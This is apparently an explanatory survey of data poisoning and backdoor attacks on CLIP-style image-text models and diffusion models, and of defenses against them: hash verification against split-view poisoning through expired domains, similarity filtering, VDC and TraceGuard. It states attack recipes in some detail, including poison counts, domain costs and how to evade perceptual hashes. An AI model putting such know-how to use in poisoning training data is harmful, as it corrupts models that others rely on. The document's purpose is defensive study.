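# Defenses against poisoning and backdoors in web-scale image-text training data

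## How poisoned image-caption pairs change a model, and where a defender can act

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker plants examples in a machine-learning model's training data that teach the model a false association. Models that link images with language are exposed to this because their developers collect hundreds of millions or billions of image-caption pairs from the web without human review. Each pair consists of an image and the text that appeared beside it, so anyone who can publish a web page can produce one.

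Research on these models focuses on two attacks. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one image, chosen in advance, as another concept. A backdoor makes the model assign the attacker's chosen concept to any image that contains the attacker's trigger, such as a small patch of coloured squares. Under either attack, the model performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary images, so the usual accuracy tests do not detect the attack.

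### How CLIP learns from pairs

Most of the experiments concern CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). OpenAI presented it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, networks that each turn an input into a vector called an embedding. Both produce vectors of the same length, so a single number can measure how similar an image and a sentence are.

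Training proceeds in batches. From a batch of $N$ pairs the encoders produce $N$ image embeddings and $N$ text embeddings, and the task is to work out which text belongs to which image. The contrastive loss measures the error. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it as

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)$$

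Here $I_j$ is the embedding of the $j$-th image and $T_k$ is the embedding of the $k$-th caption, both scaled to length 1. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which here equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number adjusted during training, and smaller values make slight differences in similarity count more. Each fraction in the first sum is the probability of the right caption for image $j$ among all captions in the batch, and each fraction in the second is the probability of the right image for caption $k$ among all images in the batch.

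Take a batch of two pairs with these invented similarities, and let $\tau$ be 0.1:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red car" |
|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| car photo | 0.2 | 0.4 |

For the dog photo, the exponentials of the two caption scores are exp(5) ≈ 148.4 and exp(3) ≈ 20.1, so the correct caption has probability 148.4/168.5 = 0.88. The correct caption for the car photo also has probability 54.6/62.0 = 0.88. Down the columns, the dog caption matches its photo with probability 0.95 and the car caption with 0.73. The negative logarithms of these four probabilities are 0.13, 0.13, 0.05 and 0.31, and their average, the loss, is about 0.15. A training step shifts the weights of both encoders slightly so that the diagonal entries, which are the scores of the matching pairs, rise relative to the others.

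A trained CLIP model can sort images into categories it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. In this method, called zero-shot classification, the user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog", encodes the captions and the image, and picks the category whose caption has the highest cosine similarity with the image. Other users keep only the image encoder and train a linear classifier on its embeddings, which is called linear probing.

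### How a few pairs plant a backdoor

Suppose an attacker wants a model to associate a patch with bananas. The attacker adds the patch to a few hundred unrelated photographs, captions each as if it showed a banana, and gets the pairs into the training data. Suppose one of these pairs, a street scene with the patch captioned "a photo of a banana", replaces the car pair above. Early in training, the similarity between the street scene and its banana caption is low. It might be 0.1, against 0.3 between the street scene and the dog caption and 0.1 between the dog photo and the banana caption. The street scene then matches its own caption with a probability of only 0.12, and the batch loss is 0.74, nearly all of it from the poisoned pair. If training raises the similarity of that pair to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.07.

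The only features common to all the poisoned pairs are the patch in the photograph and the banana in the caption. An image encoder that maps the patch to "banana" therefore lowers the loss on all of them, without raising the loss on clean images, which do not carry the patch. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) expresses the result as an inequality in which the triggered image is far more similar to the target caption than the clean image is to its own caption. Bansal and colleagues measured the shift on 500 photographs from ImageNet, the standard test collection with 1,000 categories. The average cosine similarity between a photograph and its triggered copy was 0.8 in a clean model and 0.19 in a poisoned one, where triggered images of all kinds formed a cluster of their own.

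Targeted poisoning needs no trigger. The attacker repeatedly pairs one image with different captions that name the wrong concept. At test time, the model associates only that image with the wrong concept, so the attacker must know in advance which image to target.

### How many poisoned pairs an attack needs

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, made the first measurements of both attacks on models of this type. They trained CLIP models on two web datasets, the 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions (CC3M) and a 15-million-pair subset of the YFCC photo collection. For targeted poisoning, they chose a random image and a random ImageNet category, added between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs, and counted how many of 32 trained models classified the image as that category. They varied the captions because the loss on a poisoned pair also falls if the text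 encoder moves the caption towards the image, which does not help the attacker. With many different captions, moving the one image is the simpler change.

Poisoning three pairs in 3 million (0.0001%) succeeded 40% of the time. On YFCC, poisoning 15 pairs in 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. Backdoor attacks needed more poisoned pairs. With 300 in 3 million (0.01%), an attack using a 16-by-16-pixel patch on 224-by-224 images worked half the time. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

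Later papers quote these rates, although the attacks often failed. Other researchers have since achieved higher success rates with as many poisoned pairs or fewer. Bansal and colleagues reached 95% success with 75 poisoned pairs in CC3M and 98% with 300. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports 100% success at a poisoning rate of 0.01%. The captions may explain part of the gap. Bansal's group used "a photo of a banana", which is close to the wording of the zero-shot test, while Carlini and Terzis took their backdoor captions from the training data. Bansal's group also trained for more than twice as many epochs (passes through the data), so the comparison does not establish what caused the gap.

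In a corpus of a billion pairs, the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs depends heavily on whether the attack requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of pairs. Carlini and Terzis lacked the resources to test larger datasets, so they tested smaller ones. With 300 poisoned pairs, the attack was equally strong on datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With 75, it held up to about a million pairs and weakened at two and three million. Diluting the poisons with clean data therefore helped only when there were few of them, and these tests were far below web scale. If the attack required 0.01% of the data, a billion-pair corpus would need 100,000 poisoned pairs, but the true requirement could be much lower. Larger models were more vulnerable, as networks with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor and those with 30 million always did.

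CLIP's reputation for fragility rests on a comparison with supervised classifiers. Carlini and Terzis say that poisoning those classifiers usually requires altering 1% of the training data, a hundred times the rate in their own backdoor attack. The 1% figure comes from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker may not falsify any label. An attacker who can falsify labels needs far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) planted a backdoor in a face-recognition model with about 50 images among roughly 600,000, or 0.008%, and it worked more than 90% of the time. Much of the difference between CLIP and supervised classifiers therefore comes from whether the attacker controls the labels. An attacker has to get a false label past the curators of a supervised dataset, but uncurated web data lets the poison straight in,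 as Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) point out in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*.

How quickly a model learns the poisoned pairs may also matter. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024) write in *Better Safe than Sorry* that one pass over these pairs can be enough to poison CLIP, whereas a supervised model needs several. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, they could no longer separate poisoned from clean pairs by similarity after one epoch. A year earlier, the same three researchers had said that the attack succeeds only if the model trains on the poisoned pairs consistently. The later claim is supported by a direct observation, although being unable to separate the pairs does not show that the attack already works.

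Repeated image-caption pairs can have a similar effect without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 nearly identical birthday-cake pictures with the same caption in CC3M, making up 0.03% of the dataset. They reconstructed a trigger pattern from a model trained on CC3M, and it redirected 92% of ImageNet test images. An optimized pattern can also fool a clean model, so that number alone does not prove a backdoor, but the reconstructed pattern did resemble the cake.

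### Standard triggers and measures

Later experiments reuse a handful of attacks, all designed for supervised classifiers:

- The BadNets patch, from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, is a small visible mark, such as a sticker on a stop sign.
- Blended, from Chen and colleagues, lays a second picture or a field of noise faintly over the whole image.
- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), adds a faint sinusoidal wave and leaves the labels alone.
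- WaNet, from *WaNet* (2021), bends the image by a smooth warp that people hardly notice.
- The label-consistent attack, from Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, puts the trigger on correctly labelled images that are hard to classify, so that the model falls back on the trigger. The CLIP version is cruder: a patch on images whose captions already mention the target.

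Without any defense, these attacks differ widely in strength. Huang and colleagues reported the following attack success rates using CC3M and two image encoders, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

| Trigger | Poison rate | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% (ResNet), 0.1% (ViT) | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Blended | 0.1% | 75.9% | 95.8% |
| SIG | 0.1% | 67.3% | 82.9% |
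| WaNet | 0.1% | 83.8% | 12.2% |
| Label-consistent patch | 0.07% | 95.0% | 19.0% |

A defense that cuts WaNet's success rate to 5% on the transformer has achieved very little. The same attack name can also refer to different set-ups. For Blended, Huang's group blends in a Hello Kitty picture, while Bansal's group blends in random noise at 20% strength.

For backdoors, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other categories that the model assigns to the target category. For targeted poisoning, it is either the share of attacked images that the model misclassifies as the attacker intended or the share of trained models that make the intended error. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, usually zero-shot on ImageNet. Bansal and colleagues reported about 19% for models trained on CC3M and 59.6% for OpenAI's released CLIP, so a large part of the research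 tests defenses on models much weaker than those in use.

Detectors assign a suspicion score to each pair or image. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random poisoned item scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that the detector flags, and papers often report it at the threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned ones. In a large dataset, even a low false positive rate means many clean items are flagged. If 300 of 3 million pairs are poisoned, a detector that catches 95% of them at a false positive rate of 1% flags 285 poisoned pairs and about 30,000 clean ones.

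### What the attacker controls

Many disagreements over which defense works come from different assumptions about the attacker. A data-only attacker can only add or alter training pairs. The victim chooses the loss and settings and trains the model, and the backdoor has to arise from that training. A training-control attacker trains or alters the model and then releases it. Gu and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker. Their victim outsources training, or downloads a checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from a public repository, and checks only the model's accuracy.

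An attacker can control training without being able to train CLIP from scratch. Bansal and colleagues further trained OpenAI's released model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. The attack success rate rose to 94.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%. An attacker could upload such a checkpoint as an ordinary copy of the model.

An attacker who can change the training loss as well as the data can do more. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the trigger and the weights together, and its loss includes a term intended to preserve the backdoor when a victim later retrains the model. A data-only attacker cannot add that term. A cleaning method may therefore remove every backdoor in one paper and fail in another because the papers assume different attackers, even if both report correct measurements. Some attacks can be adapted from one setting to the other.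 WaNet's original training procedure includes a noise mode that requires control of training, but Bansal's group left it out and tested WaNet as a data-only attack.

The location of the backdoor also matters. *Beyond Native Success* (2026) distinguishes attacks that enter through the image encoder, the coupling of image and text, or the text side. It audits how these backdoors behave once someone reuses the checkpoint, whereas earlier work had shown only that they exist. Carlini and Terzis had already seen backdoors that worked in zero-shot classification but not in a linear probe. Bansal's stronger attack, which used 1,500 poisons, also worked on the linear probe, with an attack success rate of 90%.

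### Text-to-image diffusion models

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion learn from the same kind of pairs and produce pictures from text. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image, and a network learns to predict that noise from the noisy image, the noise level and an encoding of the caption. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly removes part of the noise the network predicts, typically over some tens of steps, until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Most systems compute each prediction both with and without the prompt and exaggerate the difference, which makes the picture match the prompt more closely. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Its first versions used CLIP's text encoder to encode the prompt. A poisoned pair changes what such a model learns to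 draw in response to text, so the trigger is usually a word or phrase in the prompt.

### Where a defender can act

Web datasets circulate as lists of links, and anyone who buys an expired domain can replace the images hosted there. The first opportunity for defense therefore comes before training, and the last comes when a user submits an image or a prompt.

| Point of defense | What the defender has | What the defender lacks |
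|---|---|---|
| Download | Links, captions and the images now behind the links; sometimes a fingerprint of each original image | Any sign of pairs that were malicious from the start |
| Filtering | The raw pairs, and often an existing model to score them | Assurance that the scoring model is clean |
| Pretraining | The raw pairs and full control of the loss | Knowledge of which pairs are poisoned |
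| Cleaning | The finished weights and a smaller set of trusted data | The trigger, and often the original training data |
| Checkpoint testing | The weights, perhaps with a few clean images | The training data, the trigger and the target |
| Input screening | One input at a time and the model's output; sometimes the weights | Any view of how the model came about |

The first three rows don't help against an attacker who controls training, because the victim receives only the weights. Cleaning the model then depends on data that the defender trusts, often without having verified it. Bansal and colleagues assumed that the copy of CC3M they downloaded in January 2022 was clean, but Huang and colleagues later found the birthday cakes in that dataset.

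## Checking that downloaded images match the original index

Most of the largest public image-text datasets are indexes without images. Each entry holds a caption, the web address of an image and some metadata, and anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download the images. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled LAION-400M and LAION-5B, describes its datasets this way on its page *Questions, answered*. CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion pairs for the DataComp research competition, is also an index, so every user must scrape the web again, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out. Maintainers have practical reasons for leaving the images out. The images of LAION-5B would fill several hundred terabytes, and republishing them raises privacy and copyright problems.

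The maintainer processes an image when compiling the index, but the trainer downloads it months or years later. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) notes that the owner of the address can remove or replace the image in the meantime. The address may also have a new owner.

### Split-view poisoning

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) coined the term "split-view poisoning" for attacks that exploit this gap, because the maintainer and the trainer see different content at the same address. They focused on expired domains. When a domain's owner stops paying for it, anyone can register it and serve any image at the addresses still listed in the index. The new owner doesn't need to know when a trainer will download the dataset, since every later download will include the replacement. The captions still come from the index, so the attacker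 controls only the images.

To find out how much of each dataset was for sale, the researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022 and checked which of the expired ones a registrar was offering. At July 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, would have cost at most $60 a year. A selection of their results shows what $1,000 would have bought:

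| Dataset | Released | Pairs (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
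| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

Older datasets are generally more exposed, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were already hosted on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

The download figures come from an experiment in which researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every image request with an error, and logged the requests for a year. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses on those domains, requested at least one address on each domain, and made at least half of its requests there for addresses in the dataset. By this count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The true number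 is probably higher, because the rules exclude anyone who spreads a download over several machines or takes only part of a dataset, as most users of the billion-pair indexes do. About 77% of the traffic carried the default signature of one program, img2dataset, so a change to that program could protect most trainers.

The group also searched for real attacks and found none. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. Among all CC3M domains with more than ten images, only one met these criteria. It belonged to a domain squatter who returned an advertisement for every image request. A stricter comparison of the files found two more domains, but their owners had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the images. For LAION-400M, the group inspected a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with changed images, including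 the 700 with the most changes. This search would probably have found a large attack made before August 2022, but it could have missed a small one, which the group's own training run suggests may be enough.

### Poisoning LAION-400M without touching the captions

Carlini and Terzis poisoned models trained on a few million image-text pairs, using an attacker who controlled both the images and the captions. Their work left open whether an attacker who controls only images could poison a model trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

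Carlini and colleagues tested this on a local copy of LAION-400M. They chose ten ImageNet categories and, for each, found 1,000 captions that contained the category's name and whose images were on domains for sale. The domains cost no more than $1,000 in total. The researchers then replaced each category's 1,000 images with a single unrelated one. For example, the same photograph, unrelated to apples, appeared beside 1,000 different captions that mentioned apples. This is the targeted poisoning described earlier, but with real web captions instead of invented ones.

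They prepared a second set of ten attacks against the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, which blocks images whose CLIP embeddings lie close to a list of sexual concepts. They chose ten harmless images and paired each with 1,000 captions labeled unsafe in LAION's metadata. They trained one CLIP model with a ViT-B/32 image encoder for 32 epochs on the dataset containing all twenty attacks.

The model classified six of the ten images as the intended category, and the safety filter flagged nine of the other ten. Each attack altered 0.00025% of the dataset. The 60% success rate is a rough estimate because it comes from ten images and one model. Even if the ten outcomes were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 26% to 88%. The group tried only one number of poisoned images per target, so the smallest number that works at this scale is unknown. They also planted no triggers,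 so the experiment doesn't show how well a backdoor would work under the same restriction. Still, it shows that a thousand altered images can affect a model trained on hundreds of millions of real pairs.

### How a hash check works and what it costs

The group's proposed defense relies on a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string (256 bits for SHA-256, the usual choice). Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

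When the maintainer indexes image $x_i$, they compute its hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ and publish it beside the address and the caption. The trainer later downloads a file $x_i'$ from the same address, computes $H(x_i')$, and keeps the pair only if the two hashes match. Someone who has bought the domain in the meantime can remove the image from the training set but cannot replace it. The check would have removed every altered image in the LAION-400M experiment. It assumes that the maintainer is honest and that the trainer has the genuine index.

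The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only on datasets without this standard protection. Carlini and colleagues replied that almost every large dataset of the past decade lacked it, and that maintainers had a good reason not to impose it. Websites constantly resize, crop and re-encode their pictures, and each of these harmless changes produces a different hash. The group had a 2018 copy of CC3M and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A trainer who enforced the check would have lost two thirds of the dataset, mostly to changes unrelated to any attack.

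The researchers had CLIP embeddings of the original LAION-400M images but not the files, so they counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity between its current and original embeddings was below 0.99. By April 2022, five months after the release they used as a baseline, 175 million images had changed, about 43% of the dataset. None of the domains they inspected looked malicious. Checking exact hashes would probably reject more images, because re-encoding can alter every byte of a file while barely changing its embedding.

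Recent measurements on documents show a similar pattern. *RefinedGAW* (2026) is a German academic text corpus that its compilers also distribute as links. In an August 2026 test, 40% of a sample of PDF files could still be downloaded, and 56% of those were identical to the archived file, so an exact check would have kept 23% of the sample. Websites have less reason to re-encode PDFs than photographs.

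A perceptual hash is meant to avoid this loss. Typically the software shrinks the image to a small greyscale version and encodes its coarse pattern of light and dark as a string of bits. Resizing or recompressing the image changes few or none of the bits, so the trainer can accept any image whose string is close to the original's. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes.

An attacker can also exploit that tolerance. Because the algorithm and the hash to match are both public, the attacker can adjust a poisoned image's pixels until its perceptual hash agrees with the original's. Carlini and colleagues therefore concluded that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. They relied on earlier attacks on perceptual hashing and did not test such an evasion on a dataset themselves. An attacker would also have to keep the poison effective while matching the hash, and the paper does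 not measure how much harder that is.

### Which datasets and tools check hashes

After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets began to offer image hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added a verification option to img2dataset. Three large web datasets released after the paper first appeared, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, did not include hashes.

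Hashes in the index help only if the download program checks the images against them. Two older face datasets, FaceScrub and PubFig (since version 1.2), already included hashes before the warning. But when the group examined the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one script per dataset could verify the hashes.

According to its current documentation, *img2dataset* (version 1.47.0) computes and saves the SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads by default, but compares that hash with the one in the index only if the user enables this check. The documentation recommends the check to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will also reject some good images.

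A saved hash can make an image look checked when it wasn't. In *datacomp hf*, a copy of DataComp data posted by the Hugging Face user mdh98, the entry for a photograph of a tater tot casserole lists the address, the caption, the status "success" and a SHA-256 value. Under the download program's default settings, that value is computed from whatever file arrived, so a replacement image would produce an entry that looks just as valid.

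CommonPool's index includes SHA-256 hashes, which its creators added as a safeguard against poisoning. A trainer can use them to detect replaced images, but DataComp's download instructions only cover running a script that calls img2dataset, with no step for verifying the images.

LAION computed MD5 hashes for LAION-5B in March 2023 in response to the work on split-view poisoning. LAION (2024) presented them as a safeguard in Re-LAION-5B, a revised index of 5.5 billion pairs, because comparing hashes admits only images that have already been checked. The safeguard protects only trainers who run the comparison. The Hugging Face page for the dataset's English-language "research-safe" version showed 1,781 downloads in one month in 2026, but it has no dataset card, which is where instructions on safe use usually appear.

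MD5 is also a weaker function than SHA-256. *Trainwreck* (2023), which describes an attack on the training data of image classifiers, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 because an attacker might pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's. This concern probably overstates the danger from expired domains, because the practical attacks on MD5 create both matching files together, while someone who buys a domain has to match an existing image. The weakness matters more if the attacker already owns the address when the maintainer indexes it, because they could prepare a harmless image and a poisoned one with the same MD5 hash and swap them later.

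Recent accounts of large downloads focus on whether images are still available. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that 99.6 million of the 128 million images in a medium-sized DataComp pool could be downloaded. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that 76% of the 372 million DataComp URLs processed by April 2026 passed the download stage. Neither figure measures how many of the downloaded images were still the originals.

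*Theia* (2026) rebuilt part of a collection of disaster photographs distributed only as links, using a downloader that verifies that each file is complete. This check catches interrupted transfers and error pages saved as images, but it would not catch a complete image that had replaced the original.

Some newer tools, such as Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), work on whole datasets. Datasig hashes every item and condenses the hashes into a short signature, and comparing two signatures shows how similar the datasets are. This helps establish which dataset a model was trained on, but it is too coarse to detect a small attack. If an attacker replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, a signature of 1,000 values would stay the same more than 99% of the time. Finding the replacements would require comparing the datasets image by image.

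### Images that were malicious from the start

A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If the maintainer did not keep the original images, they have to hash a later download, and any image replaced before that download gets a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues describe some of the data they used to compute their own backup hashes as only near-original.

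An attacker can also publish a poisoned image before the maintainer compiles the index. This takes more luck, because the page may not end up in the dataset, but it gives the attacker control of the caption as well as the image. If the page is included, the maintainer hashes the poisoned file, so it passes every later check against that hash.

Hashes can expose such a file only if somebody has already identified it, so they would miss a newly made poisoned image. LAION removed suspected child sexual abuse material from LAION-5B by comparing the dataset's hashes with lists from child-protection organisations and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The lists contained more than 16 million hashes in total, and LAION removed 2,236 links without opening any of the images.

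Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. They did not test the idea, and it would discard the many genuine pictures that appear only once. Without this check, the trainer has to look for signs of poisoning in the content of the pairs themselves.

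## Filtering suspicious pairs before training

Many developers who train on web data already check whether captions match their images, though they do it to improve quality. They run each pair through a frozen CLIP model trained earlier on other data, compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and discard the lowest-scoring pairs. In *LAION-400M* (2021), Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues dropped every pair scoring below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. LAION-5B began as 50 billion pairs, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), so this step discarded about nine in ten. The filter makes models more accurate. In *DataComp* (2023), a CLIP model trained on the best-scoring 30% of 12.8 billion pairs reached 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 72.3% for a model trained on all of them.

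### What a similarity score catches

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) tested this filter against an attack that pairs captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. A CLIP model other than the one being attacked gave clean pairs similarity scores of around 0.25 and poisoned pairs around 0.15. Without filtering, a search for sheep returned the first aeroplane at rank 2 on average. Training only on pairs that scored at least 0.20 moved it to rank 49, about where a clean model puts it.

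The filter works here because the captions name things that are absent from the images. The basic patch backdoor and targeted poisoning also use such captions, so the same filter can detect them.

LAION-400M's index stores a similarity score for each pair, but LAION computed it from the original image. To catch images replaced through split-view poisoning, a trainer has to score the pairs again after downloading them.

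A poisoned pair whose caption fits its image gets an ordinary CLIP score. Raising the filtering threshold then removes poisoned and clean pairs at similar rates, so the poisoned share of the dataset stays about the same. Attackers can also download the public CLIP models and score their pairs before publishing them.

New poisons cannot have influenced a frozen model, but the model becomes outdated. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) notes that OpenAI's CLIP is biased towards older events, and proposes training a CLIP model that repeatedly filters its own data. This could weaken the defense against poisoning, because the model might learn to keep the poisons. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman found that one epoch of training on poisoned data was enough to make similarity useless for separating poisoned pairs from clean ones.

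Other developers replace the captions. The pipeline in *TuringViT* (2026) takes images from DataComp-1B and LAION-2B, removes low-quality ones, and generates and verifies new captions. This discards any false caption an attacker wrote. The trigger stays in the image, but it is no longer paired with the attacker's chosen concept unless the new caption also wrongly names that concept.

### Asking a vision-language model about the image

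In *VDC*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) replaced the similarity score with a set of questions. Their Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) has a language model write questions about each label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object in the image is designed for flying. A vision-language model answers these questions and some general prompts, such as a request to describe the image. The score is the share of answers that agree with the label, and VDC removes any image that scores below 0.5. If a picture of a cat is labeled "airplane" and only one of six answers agrees with the label, the score is 0.17 and VDC removes the picture.

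On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, VDC detected 99.9% of the poisoned images across six kinds of trigger and wrongly removed 2.75% of the clean ones. It did about as well on 100 ImageNet categories. Web captions are harder to filter because almost every caption would need its own questions, whereas VDC can reuse a category's questions for every image with that label. Many unpoisoned captions also don't describe their images.

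Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, later tested VDC on captions. It removed about 31% of the clean pairs from a subset of CC3M, but only 10% from COCO, whose captions people wrote to describe the images. The quality of web captions may not fully explain the CC3M result, because VDC also removed 25% of clean CIFAR-10 images in their tests, far more than Zhu's group had reported.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that VDC is unsuitable for clean-label attacks, since there is no false label to detect. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent filter that combines CLIP's predictions with those of a classifier that may already contain the backdoor. Like VDC, it is built for labelled images rather than free captions.

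### Why a successful attack leaves patterns

Similarity scores and VDC assess each pair separately, but an attack may only be visible across many pairs. *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) describes an attack that poisons text-to-image models by inserting the same logo into many training images. The paper argues that a filter has to compare images with each other to find the repetition. GPT-4o could spot the logos when given several images at once, but the paper considers this too expensive for routine filtering.

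TraceGuard also searches for patterns across a corpus. Li and colleagues start from what an attack must achieve. Let $J$ measure how strongly the trained model shows the attacker's chosen behaviour, and suppose the attack succeeds if the poisons raise $J$ by at least $\kappa$. A first-order approximation splits the increase among patterns $z$ that several poisons share, such as a trigger or a repeated association:

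$$\Delta J = R + \epsilon\sum_{z\in\mathcal{Z}} I(z)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the poison rate, $I(z)$ is the combined influence of the poisons that carry pattern $z$, and $R$ covers whatever the approximation leaves out. If $R$ is too small to make the attack succeed by itself, success requires

$$\max_{z} I(z)\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal{Z}|}\;>\;0$$

At least one shared pattern must therefore push the model towards the target. That pattern's influence depends on how many poisons carry it and on whether their gradients, the weight changes each poison would cause, reinforce or cancel each other. In a linear layer, the similarity between two examples' gradients equals the similarity of their representations times the similarity of their error signals. So poisons that reinforce each other tend to be related in ways a defender might detect.

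The inequality does not guarantee detection, because it concerns influence on the model being trained, while TraceGuard measures relationships in the embeddings of a different, frozen model. Li and colleagues treat the link between the two as a prediction to test. The bound also falls as the number of patterns $|\mathcal{Z}|$ grows, so an attacker can weaken each pattern by spreading the effect over many.

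### TraceGuard's six features

TraceGuard encodes every image and caption with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 and finds each one's ten nearest neighbours. Let $e_x$ and $e_y$ be the image and text embeddings, and let $\mathcal{N}_x(i)$ and $\mathcal{N}_y(i)$ be the $k$ pairs with the images and captions most similar to those of pair $i$. The first two features measure neighbor support in each direction:

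$$S_{x\to y}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_x(i)}\langle e_y(y_i),e_y(y_j)\rangle,\qquad S_{y\to x}(i)=\frac1k\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}_y(i)}\langle e_x(x_i),e_x(x_j)\rangle$$

A low $S_{x\to y}$ means that similar images have captions unlike this one. *LEMoN* (2024) used a related comparison to find accidental labelling errors.

Neighbor disagreement compares two routes through the corpus. One goes from a pair to its image neighbours and then to their caption neighbours, and the other takes the steps in reverse order. If the matrices $P_x$ and $P_y$ hold the weights of each step, with every row adding up to 1, the feature is the distance between the two sets of destinations:

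$$D(i)=\left\|(P_xP_y)_{i,:}-(P_yP_x)_{i,:}\right\|_2$$

Text-span frequency measures repetition. For every short phrase $z$ in the set $A(i)$ of phrases from caption $i$, TraceGuard computes the share of captions in the corpus $D$ that contain it, and keeps the largest value:

$$F(i)=\max_{z\in A(i)}\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{u\in D}\mathbf{1}\{z\in A(u)\}$$

The fifth feature, the image-text support gap, is large if a pair is close to its neighbours in one modality but not the other. The sixth, text-span erasure gain, measures how much image-to-text support rises when TraceGuard deletes one phrase from the caption.

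In a hypothetical example, six pairs each have one neighbour. Captions about the same thing have a similarity of 0.9, and other captions 0.2. Two clean photos of the same subject have a similarity of 0.9, a patched photo and a clean one of the same subject 0.8, and photos of different subjects 0.3.

| Pair | Image | Caption | Nearest image | Nearest caption | Image-to-text support | Text-to-image support |
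|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | "brown dog" | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | dog | "sleepy dog" | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 3 | car | "red car" | 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | car | "old car" | 3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | dog with patch | "ripe banana" | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
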